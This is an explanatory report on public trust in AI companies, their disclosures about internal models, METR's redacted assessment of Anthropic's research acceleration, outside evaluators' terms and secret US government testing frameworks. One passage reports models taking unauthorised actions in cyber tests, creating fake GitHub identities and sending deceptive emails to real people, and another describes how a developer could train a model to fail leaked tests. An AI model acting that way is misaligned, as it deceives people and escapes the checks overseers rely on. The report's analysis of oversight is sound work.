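The answers vary even more on extinction. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released on 30 September, found 73% somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In the ABC poll two weeks later, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in early summer, in which 27% thought extinction likely and only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. People can be concerned about something they think improbable, so these figures don't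 contradict one another, and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe.

Americans are also unusually pessimistic about AI. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about it, and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

### Questions about the companies

Quinnipiac also asked in September how much trust people had in the leaders of AI companies. Only 3% said a lot, 21% said some, 29% said not so much, and 45% said none at all. The question did not specify what the leaders were being trusted to do, so someone who thinks an executive is honest but greedy could reasonably answer "none at all".

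A survey of 1,048 adults by the polling firm Morning Consult on 6 May was more relevant to secrecy. Laughlin (2026) reports in *The AI Trust Report* that only 13% agreed that American AI companies were upfront about the limitations and potential risks of their products, and 12% that their leaders were generally credible and trustworthy. The other 87% do not necessarily think the companies conceal risks. 33% agreed that companies "dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks", so many people apparently would not endorse either statement.

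In Quinnipiac's earlier poll, from March, 76% said companies were not transparent enough about how they use AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. The question could apply to a bank that uses AI to assess loans as well as to a laboratory with an unreleased model. None of these questions was specifically about models that companies keep to themselves.

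The public strongly supports outside checks on AI. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, found that people supported government testing of AI systems and mandatory incident reporting whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The firm had less success persuading people to worry by citing other people's warnings.

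The public has less confidence in the government that would check AI companies than in the companies themselves. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. In Morning Consult's survey, the share who did not trust AI companies to use AI responsibly exceeded the share who did by 14 points. The gap for the federal government was 28 points. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate AI. If these surveys are right, a company that shows its test results only to officials, in confidence, may do little to reassure the public.

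### Other reasons for distrust

People have many reasons to dislike AI companies that are unrelated to hidden models. Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten adults in a 2026 Gallup survey expected AI to reduce American jobs over the next decade. In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. The most common complaints in Morning Consult's list were that AI products spread misinformation (39%) and threaten jobs (38%).

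Comparisons between countries also suggest that secrecy is not the main cause of distrust. Morning Consult puts net trust in OpenAI's ChatGPT (the share of people who trust it minus the share who distrust it) at about 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India, 18 in the United States and 3 in Canada. OpenAI withholds its unreleased models from the public in all four countries, so secrecy alone cannot explain these differences. Secrecy could still matter if Canadians hear more about it than Nigerians do, or mind it more. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports a broader Gallup finding that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

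Trust in AI companies also differs by party. Among Democrats, average net trust in ten leading AI brands fell from above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Both groups were rating the same companies, so secrecy alone does not explain the difference.

None of these polls can show how people reacted to Mills's report that AI companies hold models far stronger than those they sell, because the report appeared six weeks after the ABC poll ended.

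A pollster could isolate the effect of secrecy by randomly dividing people into two groups and telling only one about the unreleased models. Because the groups are random, a large difference in trust between them would be due to the information. The pollster would need about 1,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 29% trusting the companies to 24%. A third group could hear both about the models and that independent evaluators had tested them, which would show whether outside checks restore any of the lost trust.

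### Experiments on openness

Researchers have run experiments of this kind on governments, and the results suggest that openness may not be popular. In *Transparency of Public Decision-Making* (2010), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, varied how much people could see of a local council's minutes. Those who saw more information thought the council less competent than did those who saw no minutes. Those who saw only a restricted version thought it less honest. Readers may likewise hold missing passages against AI companies that publish redacted reports.

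Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues (2013) ran parallel series of three experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea, reported in *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*. In both countries, transparency had a subdued and sometimes negative effect on trust, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers attributed the difference to national culture, though two countries are too few to establish that.

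One explanation is that openness exposes people to facts they would rather not know. In *Do We Really Want to Know?*, Jenny de Fine Licht (2011) studied how officials decide which treatments public health care should pay for first, and found that openness could make the process seem less legitimate. A patient who had never thought about rationing may dislike learning that it happens, however fairly officials do it. Similarly, someone who assumed that AI companies fully understood their models would probably trust them less after reading an accurate safety test report.

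The effect of disclosure on legitimacy depends on its form. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht and three colleagues gave people short descriptions of decisions in schools. Decision-makers who met in private gained legitimacy if they carefully justified the result afterwards. Opening the meeting gained them more only when the participants behaved almost ideally, listening to one another and giving reasons. So a company might gain more by explaining well why it withheld a model than by publishing its internal arguments about it. That would suit companies, because outsiders who read only the explanation can't tell whether it gives the real reasons.

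In *25 Years of Transparency Research*, Cucciniello, Porumbescu and Grimmelikhuijsen (2017) reviewed 177 studies. They found that government transparency was fairly effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at producing trust.

Newer evidence concerns people who use AI rather than the companies that build it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments and found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were trusted less than people who kept quiet. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust more than a voluntary admission did. Whether disclosure preserves more trust than secrecy therefore depends on the risk of exposure. Suppose an admission lowers trust in a company by 10 points, exposure lowers it by 20, and an undiscovered secret has no effect. Silence is then better for the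 company's reputation only if the chance of exposure is below one half. More than two dozen people at AI companies were willing to talk to a single reporter, so executives should hesitate to assume the chance is that low.

All these experiments are weak evidence about AI companies because participants usually read something once and answer questions straight away, whereas a company's reputation forms over years. A first admission might lower trust and a long record of accurate admissions might raise it, but a single session would capture only the first effect.

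### Two opposite suspicions

An AI company's secrecy can make people suspect that it is hiding a dangerous system or, since nobody outside can check, that it is exaggerating what a system can do. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in which 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risks as a marketing stunt. About two-thirds of the public saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

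People cannot tell from everyday experience which suspicion is right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the many people who find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search, with the many building it who fear it could destroy humanity. Someone in the first group who hears that a company cannot control its latest model cannot check this by using her own chatbot. General knowledge may not help much either. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, just under half of American adults could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive people.

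The charge of exaggeration is the easier of the two to answer, because one good demonstration is enough to show that a model can do something. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did this for mathematics, and the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview did it for computer security. Neither can show that a company isn't withholding something worse. To check that, an independent party would need to compare a complete list of the company's models with records of its chip use, because a large training run that matched no listed model would need explaining.

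| Evidence | Is the company hiding a dangerous system? | Is it exaggerating? |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own statement | Proves little | Proves little |
| A striking result that anyone can check | May increase the suspicion | Answers the charge for that one ability |
| Independent tests of a named model | Answers for that model and the dangers tested | Answers for the abilities tested |
| A full list of models, checked against computing records | Shows whether large models are missing | Shows that models exist, but not how good they are |

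A company that publishes only its triumphs will therefore do well against the charge of hype and badly against the charge of concealment.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In her BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), and in later talks, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that we should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. Well-placed trust means trusting the trustworthy and refusing to trust the rest. Investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, should have trusted him less. She also notes that sensible people trust others for particular purposes. A parent may trust a teacher to teach the class but not to drive the school minibus. Similarly, someone could trust an AI company to report its test scores accurately but not to decide alone whether a model is safe.

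Experiments that measure only average trust can miss the benefit of disclosure. Imagine ten AI companies, five careful and five reckless, and a public that can't tell them apart and gives each a trust score of 50 out of 100. After good disclosure, people give the careful companies 90 and the reckless ones 10. The average is still 50, so the experiment would show no effect, even though people now know which companies to trust. If eight of the ten were reckless, average trust would fall to 26, but the disclosure would be just as useful.

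O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency. She thought that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that people who know everything they write will become public may write something bland or evasive. An engineer might describe a frightening test result frankly to colleagues but much more vaguely in a system card. But her distinction between secrecy and deception is less clear for AI companies. Secrecy makes outright lies harder to catch, and a company may also mislead most of its audience with a statement that is true of its products, such as calling the model it has just released its most capable while its staff use a better one.

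She recommends that institutions give people evidence they can use to judge whether those institutions deserve trust. A specialist can use a 200-page system card, but most people would do better with a short verdict from someone who has read it, has seen the underlying records and does not depend on the company's goodwill. To place trust well, people must also distinguish one company from another, and few Americans yet do. In Morning Consult's polling for March and April 2026, 44% had no opinion on whether to trust OpenAI, and 73% had none on whether to trust Anthropic.

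## What AI companies disclose, and how outsiders check it

Most public evidence about an AI company's models comes from documents that the company writes about itself:

| Document | What it contains | When it comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Dangerous capabilities the company will look for, and what it promises to do if it finds them | Once, with occasional revisions |
| System card | Tests, risks and safeguards of a single model | Usually when the company releases the model |
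| Risk report | Risks from all the company's models, including internal ones | Every few months |
| Internal measures | Figures on the company's own work, such as how much of its code AI writes | When the company chooses |

### What the documents contain

Cotra describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it under the version in force since July 2026, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly result from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

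This is more precise than a promise to be careful, but the company holds the data and decides which past pace to double. If it measured progress with the AECI, its capability index, doubling the average pace before late 2025 would put the threshold at 31 points a year. If it instead doubled its fastest sustained pace, and decided that pace had been 18 points a year, the threshold would be 36.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises Anthropic's second risk report, which runs to 186 pages, covers February to July 2026 and grades four kinds of danger. Two grades had worsened since the first report, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and changed its grade for known chemical and biological weapons. The admission makes the rest of the report somewhat more believable, because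 a company that wanted only to look good would have left it out. It also means the company's earlier assurances about these weapons were too favourable, even if they were made honestly.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for leaving cyberattacks out of the main dangers. He also notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, may request an external review of the company's report but had not done so.

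Internal measures are the least standardised kind of disclosure. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Tom's Hardware lists other figures from the same disclosure, taken from a recurring test in which each new model tries to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public, when it had reason to impress investors.

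Outsiders can still learn something from one such number. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argued that eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if each line was as good as before. A common economic formula shows roughly why:

output = (code)ᵃ × (other work)¹⁻ᵃ

Here a is the share of a researcher's time spent coding. If a is one half and only the code increases, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If a is one third, output doubles. But if half of the new code is padding, the useful code has only quadrupled, and these multipliers fall to 2 and about 1.6. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. The result also measures a researcher's output, and a company's models may not improve at the same rate.

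### Promises and missed deadlines

Companies began making formal promises about disclosure in July 2023, when seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, told the White House they would publish reports on the capabilities and limitations of important new models. The promise covered only public releases, so a company could use a model internally for months without reporting on it.

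At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found twelve frameworks to assess, and noted that new laws increasingly build them into their reporting requirements. Because a voluntary framework can later gain legal force, companies have a reason to write it cautiously.

The companies did not always publish on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. The delays were short, but users had the models before they had the safety information. OpenAI's case is more worrying, because a company can exempt a model from its promise by deciding that the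 model is not "frontier".

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the questions and in the list of companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

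Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company 0 on whether it discloses the five largest sources of the usage data it trains on. Anthropic had said that it trained on data from users who had opted in, but it had not broken this down by product or service. The index sensibly rewards specific answers. But it measures how much a company discloses across many subjects, so a high score does not mean that outsiders know what the company's strongest internal model can do.

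### Two disclosures in the autumn of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability of p, its loss on that piece is

−log₂ p

A model's loss is 2 if it gives the right answer a probability of one quarter, and 1 if it gives it one half. OpenAI used its own code as the test text.

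METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. One would ordinarily expect a slowdown. If every tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by a tenth, a loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73, so each increase achieves less than the one before. The sevenfold speed-up suggests that something else changed, such as the company's methods.

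OpenAI's post gave outsiders numbers they could analyse without showing them how to replicate its work. But outsiders do not have the code OpenAI used as test text, so they cannot repeat the measurement or check whether some peculiarity of that code affected the result. A sevenfold speed-up in loss also does not mean that the models' useful abilities are growing seven times faster, because although loss and ability are related, there is no known fixed rate for converting one into the other.

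Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

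These statements can both be true. New ideas get harder to find, so AI might be doing a lot of work just to keep progress steady. The situation may also have changed in the weeks between the statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely to mean any help from AI. The October statement deserves more weight because it came with measurements, but outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing more of the index and a record of what went into each model.

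### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, relied much less on the company's own account. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model. METR did not test the unreleased models itself, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says it neither asked for nor received access to them.

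Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main benchmark evidence was that AECI scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

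Some news coverage left out the qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate concerned tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and it is uncertain how well performance on such tasks predicts performance on messier work.

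METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

The interviews gave mixed evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. The staff's estimate of a 12-fold gain in their own speed came from Slack polls in which they voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though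 researchers described early signs of such contributions. Lorica adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. He distinguishes the computing power that trains a finished model from the computing power that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. He borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

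software progress = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computing⁰·⁴⁵

If both inputs quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast, but the extra labour alone would have made it only about 2.1 times as fast. Allowing for this, he estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic bought more computing power only because AI had given its researchers more to test, one could reasonably credit AI with both increases. The distinction still matters to regulators, because limiting research computing would slow progress much more if Tadepalli is right. Anthropic's records of how much computing power its experiments used would help settle the question.

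### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR disclosed that the company had removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and might help its rivals speed up their own work.

METR was allowed to publish a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. The evidence it had seen but could not describe included key intermediate measures of training, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds to this list detailed estimates of AI's own contribution to the work. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

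Anthropic's reason is easy to believe for estimates of algorithmic progress, because a rival might use them to identify promising lines of research. It is also plausible for bottlenecks, because a rival that knew what was slowing Anthropic down could avoid the same problem. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety framework, made much the same argument on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check.

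The redactions make some conclusions harder to check than others. Anyone can look at the graph of AECI scores and argue about the 1.9 figure, as several people have done. But Cotra notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration are redacted, and so is the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on AI's contribution and on bottlenecks, the two factors that largely determine whether progress will keep accelerating.

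Mowshowitz infers from METR's wording that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, since METR said its judgement rested on more than benchmarks. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together, so an outsider who saw everything might still be unsure. Some commentators want Congress to subpoena the unredacted findings.

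METR disclosed other weaknesses in the process. Anthropic turned down some requests for data. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access. These weaknesses don't show that the estimate is wrong, and a less careful evaluator might not have disclosed them.

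### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report is the clearest example of how a public document can differ from a private one. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this to investors.

METR read a private version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used its figures to calculate that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

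The framework's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling. The public sentence was true if the real figure was 1.97, but it would have been just as true at 1.2. It also left out the company's own doubt about whether it had crossed that threshold. Readers of the public version would think the company was below the threshold, without knowing that the private version put it close to the threshold and possibly past it.

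A suspicious reader could have worked this out using Grossman's reasoning about the boxed apples, though few people read risk reports this way, and they shouldn't have to. A company that wanted to seem far from the threshold would have written "not yet by a factor of 1.5" if that were true. "Not yet by a factor of 2" should therefore mean "only just below 2", which is what the private version indicated.

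In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models in existence on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed by then.

Later statements moved towards the higher figure:

| When | Source | What it gave |
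|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Public risk report | Significantly faster, but less than 2 |
| August 2026 | Private risk report | Just below 2, possibly above it |
| September 2026 | System card for Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz | At least 1.5 |
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic's filing to go public, according to Cotra | The company "may imminently meet" its threshold |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's assessment | About 2, for well-specified tasks |

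The figures are not strictly comparable, because the risk report's figure was for how much AI sped up research, while METR's main estimate was for how fast the models improved for any reason. Some of the rise may also be real progress between August and November.

METR's review came out 12 weeks after the risk report and 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models would have gained about 9 AECI points in those 16 weeks, nearly twice the average gap between the company's internal and public models. An outside review can correct the record, but one that takes this long will describe models the company has already replaced.

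Outside review can also expose poor arguments for correct conclusions. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company claimed a very low risk that its models could automate research and so cause a catastrophe. Part of the evidence was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The report also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic had not published, and METR did not examine whether the company was right to leave them out. Readers may never notice evidence omitted in this way because, unlike a redaction, it leaves no mark in the document.

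### The terms outside evaluators work under

A company that invites an outside evaluator has to settle what the evaluator may see and publish. These arrangements became more formal during 2026. For METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, four companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but had no editorial control over that version.

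In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access much like an employee's. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company has no veto over what they publish.

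Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the material to evaluators, who then publish their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, with no shares in the company. It also named SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

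In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The two companies' terms compare as follows:

| Question | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI and its assessors, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | METR controls its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic can refuse particular requests | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it |
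| Who decides whether to publish? | METR | The assessor, though OpenAI can request a delay |
| Who can redact? | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Does METR take payment? | No | No |

Under the written terms, an OpenAI assessor has less control over timing than the other company's assessor. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if a newer model replaces the one under review. The terms are otherwise similar. Both companies chose their own evaluators, and both can remove information from a report but cannot block it.

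METR's policy is to take no payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because it raises money elsewhere, including commitments of about $71 million over six months, which it announced in August 2026. But an evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs its permission to test an unreleased model, and the company can withhold that permission next time. Models that anyone can download don't require it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of such models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, as having "no company involvement".

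The main protection for readers is METR's right to disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. METR made a similar disclosure after its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions were details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them had affected the conclusions. By contrast, the redactions in November 2026 covered most of the best evidence. METR saw far more sensitive material in 2026 than in 2025, so this difference doesn't prove that companies have become more secretive.

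Companies also have a legitimate worry about security, because every organisation that holds their secrets is another place from which someone can steal them. METR reported two incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

The quality of an evaluation depends on expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, which was in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators. A second evaluator could run repeatable tests on the same model and compare the results, so readers would have to take less on trust. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace relied mostly on internal records and interviews rather than repeatable tests, so checking it would take another team with the same access.

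## What governments see, and what the law makes companies tell

An outside evaluator sees only what an AI company agrees to show. Governments can compel companies to show more, but the US federal government has relied mainly on agreements with them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require reports, though many of these go to officials rather than the public.

### Executive Order 14409

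President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had called off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are above it, after consulting other officials.

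In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, developers can ask whether a model they are building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order states that the section on the framework does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. In a law firm's briefing, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn that the framework could still become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

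The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come long before the public release. If the order had been in force when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, officials could have had the model from 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's staff. But a company that keeps a model for its own use has no release date to count back from, so the framework may miss the unreleased models that worry Mills's sources. It may also miss a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities.

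The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists other possible gaps. Major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The briefing adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would be an attractive target for attackers.

American officials were testing models before the order. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. The public may therefore learn CAISI's opinion from the company whose model it tested. For example, Anthropic's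 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on companies' cooperation, but it publishes more. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes the institute's report that two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute explained that the actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents. It also disclosed that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safety classifiers. The account is easier to believe because it reflects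 badly on the institute's own precautions as well as on the models.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the American framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

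Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August, cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. It leaves out open-weight models. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the company's own staff. If she is right, the framework would interrupt internal deployment, at least for models the company plans to release.

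Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), it asked for a fast answer because the value of the records "is measured in weeks". The White House science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything in them redacted.

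On 30 October the government refused to release another 30 records, 60 pages in all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the two sides had reached an agreement in September. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government's list of withheld records shows:

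- the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July
- a seven-page draft executive order from May, which the government cites as covering the programme's legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal, and the framework was still unpublished in early November, three months after officials had finished it.

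The messages on this list run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners for early access five weeks before the date on the framework.

One of the government's reasons for withholding the framework, the national security exemption, is also hard to reconcile with what officials said earlier. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out that the order classifies the tests and the threshold, not the framework. A White House official defended not publishing it by saying that even unclassified material need not go "to everyone". Either officials classified the document later or the official spoke imprecisely. A judge could settle this by reading the seven pages in private.

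### Which parts need to be secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests. Suppose a test contains 100 hidden software flaws and a model can find 40 of them. If half the flaws leak and the developer trains the model on the answers, the model will find all 50 leaked flaws and about 20 of the other 50. Its score rises from 40 to about 70, although its real ability has hardly changed. A developer that wanted to avoid the "covered" label could instead train its model to fail at the leaked tasks. Leaked tests might also show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA considers important.

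A Semafor column argues that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which the government would want to keep private anyway. But it concedes that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, and that a wholly secret process doesn't inspire confidence.

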